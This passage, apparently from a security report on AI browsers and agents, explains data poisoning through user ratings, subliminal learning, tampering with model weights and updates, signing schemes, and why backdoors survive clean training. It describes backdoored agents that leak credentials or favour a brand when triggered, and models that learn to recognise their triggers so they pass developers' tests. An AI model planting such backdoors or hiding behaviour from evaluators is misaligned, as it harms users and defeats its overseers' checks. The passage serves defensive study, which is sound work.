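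For most of their tests they used a training method called KTO, which needs only single ratings, not comparisons between answers. For an answer with a rating $f$ of $+1$ or $-1$, the quantity that training lowers is

$$1 - \sigma\big(f\,\beta\,[r - z_0]\big), \qquad r = \log p_{\text{new}} - \log p_{\text{old}}$$

Here $p_{\text{new}}$ is the probability the model being trained gives the answer, and $p_{\text{old}}$ is the probability before training. The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, $\beta$ controls how strongly ratings count, and $z_0$ corrects for how far the model has drifted overall. Training therefore raises the answer's probability after a thumbs-up and lowers it after a thumbs-down. Aiming for half and half makes sense because an answer the model never gives can't be rated, and one it always gives can't become more likely.

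The researchers trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 ratings, 200 of which were the attacker's. They then asked the model about the same subjects without the attacker's wording.

| What the attacker planted | Two-option question | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 5% before, 51% to 65% after | no lasting effect |
| False financial news | 34% before, 80.7% after | no lasting effect |
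| Insecure program code | 53% after | 60% after |

The two-option results are less dramatic than they look. A model that picked at random would choose the false option half the time, so a rate of 51% means the model had stopped rejecting the invented animal, not that it had come to prefer it. The question also supplies the false answer, whereas ordinary users ask open questions. On open questions, the false facts had no lasting effect even with 2,000 poisoned ratings out of 5,000. In a preliminary run with 5,000 out of 10,000, they appeared in 16% of answers.

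Insecure code was much easier to plant. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because the model could already write it, and the ratings only had to make it do so more often. Planting a preference among real products may be more like planting insecure code than planting the invented animal, since the model's training data already includes the brands and people's recommendations for each. The study didn't test product preferences, which matter most for a shopping agent.

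The amount of honest feedback made little difference in the two-option test. With false financial news, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced a 73% success rate. Hillel and colleagues also tried DPO, a method that trains on pairs of answers. Its effect appears considerably weaker, at 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones, although they called it comparable.

### How many accounts an attacker would need

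Hillel and colleagues describe their attacker as a single user. This is possible if the provider trains on every rating and lets one person submit hundreds of them. Suppose instead that it trains on a random share $q$ of ratings and accepts at most $k$ from each account. To get $n$ poisoned ratings into the training data, an attacker needs about

$$\text{accounts} = \frac{n}{q\,k}$$

If the provider uses 1% of ratings and caps each account at 20 ratings, an attacker needs 1,000 accounts to get 200 poisoned ratings through and 25,000 accounts to get 5,000 through. These figures are invented for illustration, because providers don't publish theirs. Fraudsters run fake accounts on this scale, but a thousand accounts that all praise the same unusual answer would be fairly easy to spot. Removing near-identical requests would also weaken the attack, which depends on repetition.

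The calculation assumes that success depends on the number of poisoned ratings, not their share of the total. The experiments support this for two-option questions with up to 10,000 honest ratings. Attempts to plant false facts in answers to open questions succeeded only when half of all ratings were poisoned, which no outsider could achieve on a popular product.

User ratings can change a commercial model for everyone at once. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and began withdrawing it three days later. The company explained that it had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training as an extra reward, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. This happened without any attack on the model, because millions of ordinary users had rewarded answers that pleased them. OpenAI's tests before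 release did not stop the update.

### Subliminal learning

A developer can also pass on a bias by training one model on another's output, even when the output has nothing to do with the bias. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues named this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and discarded any list containing anything else. They then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same underlying model, on 10,000 of the lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

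The effect also occurred with a teacher that had become generally malicious after training on insecure code. The team removed its lists containing numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but a student trained on the rest still gave harmful answers to almost 10% of ordinary questions. Students trained on lists from normal teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

The mathematics explains why this can happen when the teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher has moved from those weights by a small amount $\Delta$, in the direction that produces the trait. On some input, this changes its output by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small training step of size $\eta$ to bring its own output closer to the teacher's, its weights move by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between the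 two movements is

$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

which can't be negative. So imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, moves the student towards the teacher's trait or leaves it where it was, but doesn't move it away. This holds strictly only for small steps, and it says nothing about two models with different starting weights, whose individual weights don't correspond.

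The experimental results are consistent with this. The trait generally did not pass between models built on different bases, but it did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly began from the same initial weights. Later in 2025, Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect is also fragile, and that rewording the requests given to the teacher usually suppressed it.

The condition about starting weights makes hidden transfer less likely in some of the obvious cases for AI browsers. Google has said it trained early versions of Gemini Nano, Chrome's on-device model, by distillation, which means teaching a small model to reproduce a larger one's output. Models of different sizes can't start from identical weights. The same applies to the 70-billion-parameter teacher and 8-billion-parameter student in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments. In both cases, a biased teacher could still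 pass on its preference openly, through answers or browsing records that favour a brand, and a filter would have some chance of catching those.

The risk is greater when a company uses one version of its model to write training data for the next and builds both on the same base model. If someone has biased the first version towards a brand, the second might inherit that bias even if the company removes every mention of the brand from the data.

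## Tampering with model updates, and what signing can and cannot guarantee

An attacker with no influence over a model's training might still change the finished model, or the instructions that go with it, on its way to users. The method depends on where the weights run. Chrome's Gemini Nano, for example, runs on users' own computers, and Google has documented how the browser downloads and replaces its weights.

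### How Chrome delivers Gemini Nano

According to Google, Chrome usually downloads Gemini Nano when a website first calls one of the browser's built-in AI functions, such as the summariser. It first runs a small graphics program to measure the computer's speed. Depending on the result, it chooses one of the two variants of the model, runs the model on the main processor instead of the graphics chip, or downloads nothing. Google (2024) asked for either more than 4 GB of graphics memory, or at least 16 GB of ordinary memory and four processor cores.

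Chrome checks for a new version of the base model whenever the browser starts, and for new adapters every day. Each base-model update is a complete download, because the weights can differ greatly between versions and patching such large files is slow. The old model keeps working until the new one is ready, and Chrome then sends the next request to the new model without a restart. A new adapter can be added to the existing base model, but a new base model always needs new adapters.

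This speed would also help an attacker. If someone got a malicious adapter into Google's releases, it could reach the computers that use it within about a day, without anyone clicking anything. Users can look up the installed version on an internal Chrome page, but a website that relies on the model can't check which version it is getting.

Chrome uses Gemini Nano to detect scams, so a backdoor in a tampered copy could in principle make it treat a fake shop as harmless whenever a certain phrase appeared on the page. The tampered copy would not control an agent's clicks, because Gemini Nano doesn't run auto browse.

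### The dispute over the 4 GB download

In early May 2026, the computer scientist Alexander Hanff complained that Chrome was installing the model without asking. His article on That Privacy Guy, *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, describes a Chrome profile he created for an automated test, in which no one had ever typed or clicked. The Mac's log of file changes showed Chrome creating a folder, downloading about 4 GB of weights and moving them into place, all in under 15 minutes. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* says its reporter found the same file on another Mac.

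Hanff blamed a background-download feature that Google switches on remotely, but his test was also loading websites, and any of them could have started the download by calling an AI function. He argued that the download breaks European privacy law, which generally requires consent before a company stores information on someone's device, though this is his opinion and not a regulator's finding.

Google replied that the model uninstalls itself when a computer runs short of resources, and that in February it had begun adding a setting to remove the model. *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (Android Authority, 2026) reports finding no such setting on a Mac on 6 May. By August, according to *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (Kerns, 2026), it was in Chrome's settings under "System", labelled "On-device AI". Turning it off deletes the model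 and stops Chrome from downloading it again, but deleting the file by hand does not prevent another download. Kerns also reported that Chrome now requires about 20 GB of free space before installing the models, although they take up about 4 GB once installed.

The complaint was about consent and disk space, and nobody reported that the weights had been altered. Removing the local model does not affect the models on Google's servers. Hanff pointed out that the "AI Mode" button in Chrome's address bar sends queries to those servers, which users who had heard about the local model might not expect.

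When a provider replaces a server-side model, nothing new reaches the user's disk, so an attacker would have to get into the provider's systems to tamper with the update. But outsiders could not compare the old and new weights, which they can do with Gemini Nano if they have saved copies.

### Changes before the release

Someone with access to the training job could add data, alter the rewards or start the run from different weights. The resulting model would look like the output of a normal training run. No browser maker appears to have reported such a case.

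Someone who can write to the place where a developer stores finished weights doesn't need to touch the training at all. In 2023, the company Mithril Security demonstrated this with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. It used an editing method that changes a single matrix of weights, $W$, in one layer:

$$W' = W + u v^{\top}$$

The method chooses the vectors $v$ and $u$ so that $v$ makes the change take effect mainly when the model processes a particular subject, and $u$ makes the model then give the new answer. The edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon, but its score on a standard test differed from the original's by only about 0.1 percentage points. Mithril uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under a name almost identical to that of GPT-J's real developer.

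A developer who starts from another organisation's base model or adapter could download something like this by mistake. The download could also contain ordinary malware. Microsoft distinguishes between tampering with a model's code and tampering with its weights. Malicious code runs on the developer's computer, sometimes as soon as someone loads the model, and malware scanners can look for it. Poisoned weights are only numbers, so they do nothing to the computer that loads them and contain no malicious code for a scanner to detect.

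Malicious code can hide in model files because many developers have saved weights in Python's pickle format, which can include instructions that run when a program opens the file. Hugging Face developed safetensors, an alternative that holds only the numbers and a description of how they are arranged. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found it in 6.6% of models released with weights. That figure is surprisingly low for a format that became the default in 2023, and it may be an undercount. Safetensors would not have prevented Mithril's demonstration, because the false answer was in the numbers themselves.

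The format also can't protect someone who runs a separate malicious program that comes with the model. In May 2026, an attacker uploaded a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model to Hugging Face, with a nearly word-for-word copy of the original's description. The repository included a script, disguised as the model's loader, that delivered software for stealing data from Windows computers, according to Open Source For You's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Masquerading As OpenAI Release Hits 244K Downloads*. The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list within 18 hours. The Hacker News (2026) reported suspicions that someone had inflated its download count of 244,000.

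### Stolen keys and hijacked updates

Software makers sign their releases with a secret key so that users' computers can check that the files are genuine. An attacker who steals the key can make a malicious file look official. In the months before Atlas closed, OpenAI twice had to replace the certificate that identified the browser's Mac version as its own.

The first incident began on 31 March 2026, when attackers published a malicious version of Axios, a programming library. An automated process that OpenAI used to prepare its Mac applications for release downloaded and ran it. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), that process had access to the signing certificate for Atlas and the ChatGPT desktop application. OpenAI judged from the order of events that the attackers probably had not obtained the certificate, but treated it as stolen anyway.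 It traced the incident to its own configuration, which used a label that can point to different code over time instead of one fixed version, and accepted new packages without a waiting period.

In May, malware from another library reached two employees' computers. The attackers took some credentials from code repositories that those employees could access. These repositories contained signing certificates for several operating systems. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the company was introducing stronger protections after the first incident, but these two computers didn't have them yet. OpenAI found no altered software in either incident. A stolen certificate could have helped someone distribute a fake copy of Atlas, but it would not have changed the model, which ran on OpenAI's servers.

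Attackers have sent malicious updates to browser extensions, the small programs that users add to a browser. In November 2025, an attack on software developers exposed secrets belonging to Trust Wallet, which makes an extension for storing cryptocurrency, including its key for publishing to Google's Chrome Web Store. The attackers used the key in December to upload a tampered version, bypassing the company's internal approval process. The store reviewed this version and released it automatically, and the attackers stole $8.5 million, according to Security Affairs' *Trust Wallet confirms second Shai-Hulud supply-chain attack, $8.5M in crypto stolen*.

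A year earlier, attackers had tricked an employee of the security company Cyberhaven into giving away credentials for the same store. They published a version of the company's extension that collected cookies and session tokens, which can let an attacker into accounts where the user is already signed in.

### An unauthorised change to the system prompt

A provider can also change a model's behaviour for everyone by editing the system prompt, the instructions it adds to every conversation. This takes a few minutes and doesn't require retraining the model. On 14 May 2025, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, used on the social network X. Grok then kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. IT-Online reported that, according to xAI, the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

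The person responsible had bypassed xAI's review process. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review, set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, and publish Grok's prompts. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February (The Decoder, 2025). Publishing the prompts lets outsiders look for suspicious instructions, but they still have to trust that the server uses the published version.

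Only Mithril altered a model's weights, and it did so as a demonstration. The fake Privacy Filter and the hijacked extensions contained malicious code, and Grok's behaviour came from a written instruction. These incidents make it plausible that an attacker could deliver a backdoored model in the same ways, and a backdoor in the weights would be harder for reviewers to find than malicious code.

### How hashes and signatures work

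The simplest protection is a hash, a code that some image datasets now include for each picture. SHA-256, a common hash function written $H$ below, produces 256 bits for a file of any size, and finding another file with the same hash is meant to be infeasible. A developer can publish the hash on the download website so that users can compare it with the hash of their own copy. This catches accidental damage, but an attacker who controls the website can replace both the file and the published hash.

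A digital signature solves this with a pair of keys. The developer keeps the private key secret and builds the public key, or a hash of it, into software that users already have. If $M$ is the file that the developer released and $M'$ is the file that arrived, then

$$s = \text{Sign}\big(k_{\text{private}}, H(M)\big)$$

$$\text{Verify}\big(k_{\text{public}}, H(M'), s\big) = \text{true only if } H(M') = H(M)$$

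An attacker can't produce a valid signature $s$ for a different file without the private key.

Chrome uses this method for its components, the parts it updates separately from the browser. They arrive as signed archives, and the code that installs them includes a hash of the expected public key, according to *Component Updater*, a documentation page from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. The page does not mention Gemini Nano, but Hanff's log shows Chrome unpacking the model the same way as its other components, so the same check probably applies.

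Hanff also found that a small control file for the model had been sent over an unencrypted connection. Someone on the same network could see or block the file, but the signature should let Chrome detect and reject an altered version.

A signature proves who released a file and that nobody has changed it since. Google (2025) says its signing software is meant to let users verify that they have "exactly the model that was created by the developers". Neither signing a model nor verifying its signature tests how the model behaves.

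Suppose a browser maker trains an on-device shopping agent, and an attacker has planted 450 poisoned steps in its browsing records, about as many as Boisvert and colleagues needed for a reliable backdoor. The trained model puts the wrong water filter in the basket whenever a certain brand name appears on the page. The maker's tests don't include that brand, so the model passes them. The maker then hashes the weights, signs the hash and publishes the file.

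Each user's browser downloads the weights, calculates their hash and confirms that it matches the signature. The check has worked correctly, because nobody changed the file after the maker signed it. If a researcher later removed the backdoor and offered a repaired copy, the browser would reject it because it would lack the maker's signature.

### Old versions and separated keys

Old signatures can remain valid after a developer fixes a problem. If version 5 of the shopping agent has a backdoor and version 6 does not, an attacker who controls a download server could keep offering version 5 with its genuine signature. In a rollback attack, the attacker gets a computer to replace a newer version with an older one. In a freeze attack, the attacker hides newer versions so that the computer keeps the old one.

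The Update Framework, a design for software updates that grew out of research published by Justin Samuel, Justin Cappos and colleagues in 2010, addresses both attacks. Instead of only signing the file, the developer signs four lists:

- the targets list, with the hash and size of each file in the release;
- the snapshot list, with the current version number of the targets list, so that an attacker can't combine parts of different releases;
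- the timestamp list, which identifies the latest snapshot and expires quickly, often within a day;
- the root list, which names the keys allowed to sign all the lists.

The user's software rejects any list with a lower version number than one it has already accepted, which stops rollback. It also rejects expired lists, so an attacker can't hide a new release for long. A fresh installation has no record of earlier versions, so its protection depends mainly on the expiry dates.

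The lists have separate keys because some keys are easier to steal than others. A server has to sign the timestamp list constantly, so that key must stay online. The keys for the root and targets lists can stay offline. The developer can also require several people to sign the root list. If any three of five keys are enough, and a thief has a 5% chance of getting each one independently, the chance of getting at least three is

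$$\sum_{j=3}^{5} \binom{5}{j} (0.05)^j (0.95)^{5-j} \approx 0.0012$$

or about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key. But the calculation only holds if someone who steals one key is no closer to stealing the others. OpenAI's second incident involved certificates for several operating systems in repositories that the same two employees could reach. Splitting a key into five would add little protection if all five were in one such place.

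Transparency logs make it easier to discover that someone has misused a key. The open-source project Sigstore lets a developer sign in with an ordinary online account and issues a certificate valid for only a few minutes. It then adds the signature to a public log that doesn't allow changes to existing entries. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows how a user checks a model by specifying which account should have signed it and which company should have confirmed the login.

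The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one hash remains. Someone can prove that an entry is in a log of $n$ entries by supplying only about $\log_2 n$ hashes, which is 30 for a log with a billion entries. If a thief signs a model with a stolen account, the real owner can find the signature in the public log. The log doesn't prevent the theft, and it helps only if the owner watches it.

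### Records of how a model was made

A build attestation is a signed record of how a file was produced, including the code, the inputs and the build system. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard that grades such records. Its first build level requires that a record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to create and sign the record. The third also requires the service to separate jobs from one another and keep the signing key away from the steps that a developer can edit. The Axios incident is an example of what can happen without this separation, since the malicious library ran in the same process that had access to OpenAI's certificate.

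For a model, the build is the training run, and the record would list the training code, the datasets and the starting weights by their hashes. If someone replaced the finished weights in storage, the hash of the replacements would not match the record, and the developer could refuse to sign them.

An attestation is harder to check for a model than for an ordinary program. Outsiders can sometimes rebuild a program from its source code and confirm that the result is identical. But two training runs on the same data usually produce slightly different weights, because chips working in parallel don't always add numbers in the same order, and repeating a large run would cost too much. People who rely on the attestation therefore have to trust the system that produced it.

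The record also wouldn't show that a dataset was poisoned, but it becomes useful once someone has discovered the poisoning by other means. Maruseac (2025), of Google's open-source security team, proposes combining signatures, SLSA records and other documentation so that developers could search for every model trained on a dataset known to be bad. Such a search would currently miss most models on Hugging Face. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the descriptions of 1.92 million models there and found that only 7.1% listed training datasets and 29.6% named a base model.

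The table shows how these checks would apply to each point where someone could make a change.

| Where the change happens | Signature check on the user's computer | What else might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data or training job | Passes | An attestation, if someone recognises a bad input |
| Stored weights, before signing | Passes | A mismatch with the hash recorded after training |
| Outside base model or adapter | Passes | The supplier's signature, if the change came after it |
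| Any file, with a stolen signing key | Passes | An unexpected entry in a transparency log |
| Download server | Fails for an altered file, may pass for an old one | Version numbers and expiry dates |
| System prompt or weights on a server | No check takes place | The provider's own reviews and logs |

### Who signs models in 2026

The main standard for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented it in June 2025, two months after Google, NVIDIA and the AI security company HiddenLayer released the first stable version of the software.

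A large model usually consists of many files. Signing software calculates a hash for each file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. One signature covers the whole model, so verification fails if an attacker replaces a configuration file, even if the weights are unchanged. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, developers can sign with a plain private key, a certificate, or Sigstore.

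The clearest example of a company that signs its models is the chip maker NVIDIA, which has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF has worked with Google to build signing into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. In March 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI (2026) published a guide to signing that includes stages of adoption and NVIDIA's experience. Nobody seems to have published a count of the signed models on the main hubs.

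A signature also protects only people who check it. Someone who insisted on a valid OpenAI signature would not have installed the fake Privacy Filter. But as long as many genuine models are unsigned, most people who download a model have no reason to be suspicious when it has no signature.

When a model runs on the provider's servers, users have no model file to check. Sharif proposes, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, that providers sign their weights, link a signing key to each running copy of a model, and sign every answer. One aim is to stop providers from secretly substituting a weaker model. The draft is one person's proposal, not a standard. Even if providers adopted it, users would learn only which model had answered, and that model could still contain a backdoor.

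### Staged release and fast withdrawal

A provider can limit the damage from a bad version by releasing it to a small group first and watching for problems. This works well for faults that affect many people, such as crashes or strange answers. A backdoor with a rare trigger is much less likely to show up. If the first group uses the model $N$ times, the trigger is present in a share $p$ of those uses, the attack works with probability $a$, and a share $r$ of affected users report it, then

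$$\text{expected reports} = N\,p\,a\,r$$

Suppose a million people use the model once a day for a week, which makes seven million uses. If the trigger appears once in 100,000 uses, the attack works half the time and one victim in a hundred reports it, the provider can expect

$$7{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00001 \times 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.35$$

reports. The chance of receiving even one is about 30%. These figures are invented, but the backdoor would have changed 35 people's purchases and would most likely go on to the full release. An attacker who used a future event or product name as the trigger could avoid the test period altogether.

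Companies can also wait before they install other people's updates. After the Axios incident, OpenAI began enforcing a minimum age for new software packages, so that others would have time to discover a malicious one. The two computers affected in May didn't have this setting yet, and OpenAI says the setting would have prevented the download. But waiting also delays urgent security fixes, unless the company makes exceptions for them.

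The sooner a bad version is withdrawn after discovery, the fewer additional people are affected. Cyberhaven removed the malicious version of its extension within 60 minutes of discovering it, then released a clean one, according to RH-ISAC's *Cyberhaven Extension Compromise Part of Broader Campaign Affecting Multiple Chrome Extensions*. Revoking a certificate takes longer because it can also block genuine software. After each incident, OpenAI gave Mac users about a month to update before it fully revoked the old certificate. Meanwhile, it worked with Apple to stop new software signed with that certificate from passing Apple's checks, and said it would revoke the certificate sooner if it found misuse.

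Chrome's delivery system would help Google replace a bad version of Gemini Nano, but some computers could be slow to receive the fix. Chrome checks for a new base model when it starts, so a browser left open for two weeks might keep the old one for that long. The replacement is another full download that requires an unmetered connection, so a laptop that only uses a phone's mobile data might never get it. Hanff found that Google controls the model's release through remote settings, so Google could perhaps switch the model off in such cases.

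A server-side model is easier to withdraw because the provider can send everyone's requests back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did after the flattering GPT-4o update. In either case, the provider needs a clean version to switch to. If earlier versions were trained on the same data that introduced the backdoor, reverting to one may not remove it.

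## Why a backdoor can survive further training and new versions

Suppose a browser's shopping agent has a backdoor, and some weeks later the maker releases a new version. The backdoor may outlast the update in three ways:

- **In the weights.** The maker trains the same model further on clean data, but this doesn't remove the backdoor.
- **In the data.** The maker trains a new model from scratch, but the poisoned pages or browsing records are still in the training data, so the new model learns the backdoor again.
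- **By descent.** The new model starts from the old model's weights, or learns from text or browsing records that the old model produced.

A new version built on an older model's weights inherits any backdoor in them, but keeps it only if the backdoor also survives the later training.

| What the update contains | Likely effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|
| New browser software, same model | None |
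| Same model after more training on clean data | Anything from almost no effect to nearly complete removal |
| New model trained from scratch on the same poisoned data | The new model probably learns the backdoor again |
| New model trained from scratch on clean data plus the old agent's browsing records | Removes it, unless the old agent passed it on through the records |
| New model trained from scratch on clean data alone | Removes it |

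A version number doesn't tell users which of these they have received.

### Why clean training may leave a backdoor alone

If the clean data never contains the trigger, a model that leaks passwords when it sees the trigger can do as well in training as one that never leaks them. Ordinary training therefore doesn't directly penalize the backdoor.

Clean training can still weaken a backdoor as a side effect, because the same weights produce both the normal and the malicious behaviour. Let $L_{\text{clean}}$ be the model's loss on the clean data and $L_{\text{bd}}$ its loss on the attacker's behaviour, which is low when the backdoor works well. One small training step of size $\eta$ on clean data changes it to roughly

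$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta_{\text{new}}) \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, \nabla L_{\text{bd}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{clean}}$$

If the two gradients are unrelated, their product is about zero and the backdoor stays as it was. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative and the backdoor weakens. If they point the same way, clean training strengthens the backdoor. The product is also close to zero when the model already does well on the clean examples, because there is little left to learn and the weights hardly move.

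In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used this approximation to study which backdoors survive fine-tuning. They found that backdoors survived better when they were stronger to begin with and their gradients conflicted less with the gradient of the clean data. (Zhang and colleagues, who studied poisoned pretraining, are a different team.)

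Clean data can be much more effective at weakening a backdoor when it contradicts the malicious behaviour itself, even if it never includes the trigger. Souly and colleagues tested this on their backdoor that made a model switch to German. They fine-tuned two poisoned versions of GPT-3.5-turbo on German questions with English answers, and about 100 of these examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%. The same treatment cut it almost to zero in Pythia, the open model they had poisoned during pretraining.

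But a developer who does this has to know roughly which behaviour to train against. Safety training already teaches models not to obey harmful requests. A developer is much less likely to think to train a model not to favour one water filter when a page mentions a particular brand.

### Sleeper Agents and what followed

The best-known experiment on persistence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic. They fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude models to have one of two backdoors. One made the model insert security flaws into the code it wrote, and the other made it reply with a hostile phrase. The backdoors often survived subsequent safety training.

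The safety training included supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model to stop it. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately. Such a model would behave well in the developer's tests and still misbehave when it met the real trigger. The backdoors lasted best in larger models and in models that reasoned privately before answering, according to Souly and colleagues. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective method, especially on smaller models.

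Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning finished models on large amounts of malicious data. They showed what could happen once a model has a backdoor, but not whether an outsider could plant one that lasts. Zhang and colleagues tested this by poisoning only the pretraining data. In their strongest attack, the trigger made models produce gibberish in up to 100% of responses, even after clean fine-tuning and preference training. The attack worked about as well when poison made up 0.01% of the pretraining tokens instead of 0.1%, and it still had a clear effect at 0.001%.

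The backdoor for obeying harmful requests did not survive, which seems to contradict *Sleeper Agents*. The trigger still changed what the models wrote, but often made them incoherent instead of harmful. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, trained on only about 5% of the full dataset, weren't capable enough to learn the behaviour properly. Another possible reason is that the later safety training taught the models how to respond to harmful requests, which would have directly countered the planted behaviour, much as the English answers did in the German experiment.

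Neither study tested agents. Hu and colleagues later found that a malicious command planted in pretraining could survive a small but complete post-training process.

### Agents retrained on clean data

Boisvert and colleagues tested what happens when a developer downloads a base model that already has a backdoor and fine-tunes it on clean data. For the tool-use test, they took models whose earlier training data was 50% poisoned and trained them on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples. Each set included 70 airline customer-service conversations, and the rest were general examples of tool use. The models became better airline agents at first, but the attack success rate stayed above 90%.

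In the web test, a model trained on 25% poisoned data was retrained on the same collection of browsing records with all the poison removed. The attack success rate remained at 100%.

This defence may be fairly weak, although Boisvert and colleagues describe it as strong because the clean records come from the same source as the poisoned ones. They made the poisoned examples by altering copies of clean ones, so the model had probably already learned from the clean originals. Training on them again would have produced small gradients and changed the weights very little. Both tests also began with far more poison than an outsider could normally supply, which may have made the backdoors unusually strong.

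They then tried reinforcement learning on a tool-use model with a more modest 5% of poison in its training data. The method was GRPO, in which the model attempts the same task several times and training favours the attempts that did better than the others. If attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, its score is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes an action more likely if the attempt it was part of had a positive score, and less likely if the score was negative. The reward was 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, and none of the 200 training tasks contained the trigger.

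| Stage | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| After one pass through the tasks | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| After two passes | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| After three passes | 45.3% | 99.6% |

The agent became noticeably better at its job, but the backdoor hardly changed. Including the trigger in the training tasks might not have helped, because an agent that leaks the customer's details and then finishes the job earns the same reward as one that only finishes the job. The developer would need a reward that also penalised the leak.

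Zhan and colleagues got a very different result with software-engineering agents. Their backdoor made an agent upload a file of passwords and keys when it read code containing a certain comment. The backdoor worked in all 100 tests before the clean training, which was fine-tuning on 5,000 records of successful work followed by reinforcement learning on 1,600 tasks.

| Model size | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
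|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, but reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. In a second experiment, with the trigger near the start of the agent's work, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. With only 100 tests, that increase could be due to chance.

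The 30-billion-parameter result is also less realistic than the others because planting the backdoor cut the share of benchmark tasks the model solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop that a developer would probably notice.

The clean records may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Zhan and colleagues kept them separate from the data used to plant the backdoor, so their models had more to learn from them than the web agent did from records it had already seen. The studies also counted success differently. Zhan and colleagues counted one response per test, whereas Boisvert and colleagues counted a whole task as a success for the attacker if the agent leaked data at any point. If an agent meets the trigger at $k$ steps of a task and misbehaves with probability $p$ each time, independently, the chance of at least one malicious action is

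$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a backdoor has a $p = 0.2$ chance of working on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that it works at least once in $k = 10$ attempts is 89%. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the true figure would probably be lower. But a browser agent may see the same brand name on many pages, so a backdoor that works one time in five could still affect most of its shopping trips.

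### How much a backdoor fades

A poisoned model may not stay poisoned permanently. Vasilios Mavroudis, who worked on the study by Souly and colleagues, told Fortune that preliminary evidence suggests further training on curated, clean data helps the effects fade (Nolan, 2025, *A small amount of bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI*).

That study found that the backdoor faded slowly during pretraining. Souly and colleagues trained a nearly finished copy of Pythia on five batches of poisoned data, then continued with clean text for the remaining thousand or so steps of its original training. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. At that rate, it would fall as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 1,000 and 10,000, so each further reduction of the same size takes much more training than the last.

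The way the poison was mixed into the training data also affected how quickly the backdoor faded. In one comparison, a backdoor that faded faster at first was stronger than the other after 3,000 steps of training on clean data. Souly and colleagues tested only three mixtures this way and drew no general rule from them.

Clean training could also help an attacker by making the backdoor harder to notice. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes also switched to German when it saw a phrase that merely resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly stopped these mistaken switches, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. A developer who tests the model soon after the poisoning might therefore find the backdoor by accident, but would be less likely to do so later. An attacker whose poisoned data enters early in pretraining gets this benefit without extra work.

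Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored Llama model further on ordinary, harmless examples. After 100,000 of these, the attack success rate was close to zero, however much poison they had used. That is 20 times as many examples as in the largest clean set in the tool-use test by Boisvert and colleagues, but the behaviours and training settings differed too much for a direct comparison.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) tracked several common kinds of backdoor through two rounds of clean fine-tuning. The models had between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the backdoors made them refuse to answer when asked whether a piece of text was positive or negative. The first round used clean examples of that task, and the second added mathematics and programming.

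The table gives the attack success rates for the two larger models. In the first two methods, the attacker poisons the training data, using a trigger that is either made of rare words or found by searching for wording the model learns easily. In the third, the attacker edits the weights directly, much as Mithril did to make a model give a false answer about the first person on the Moon.

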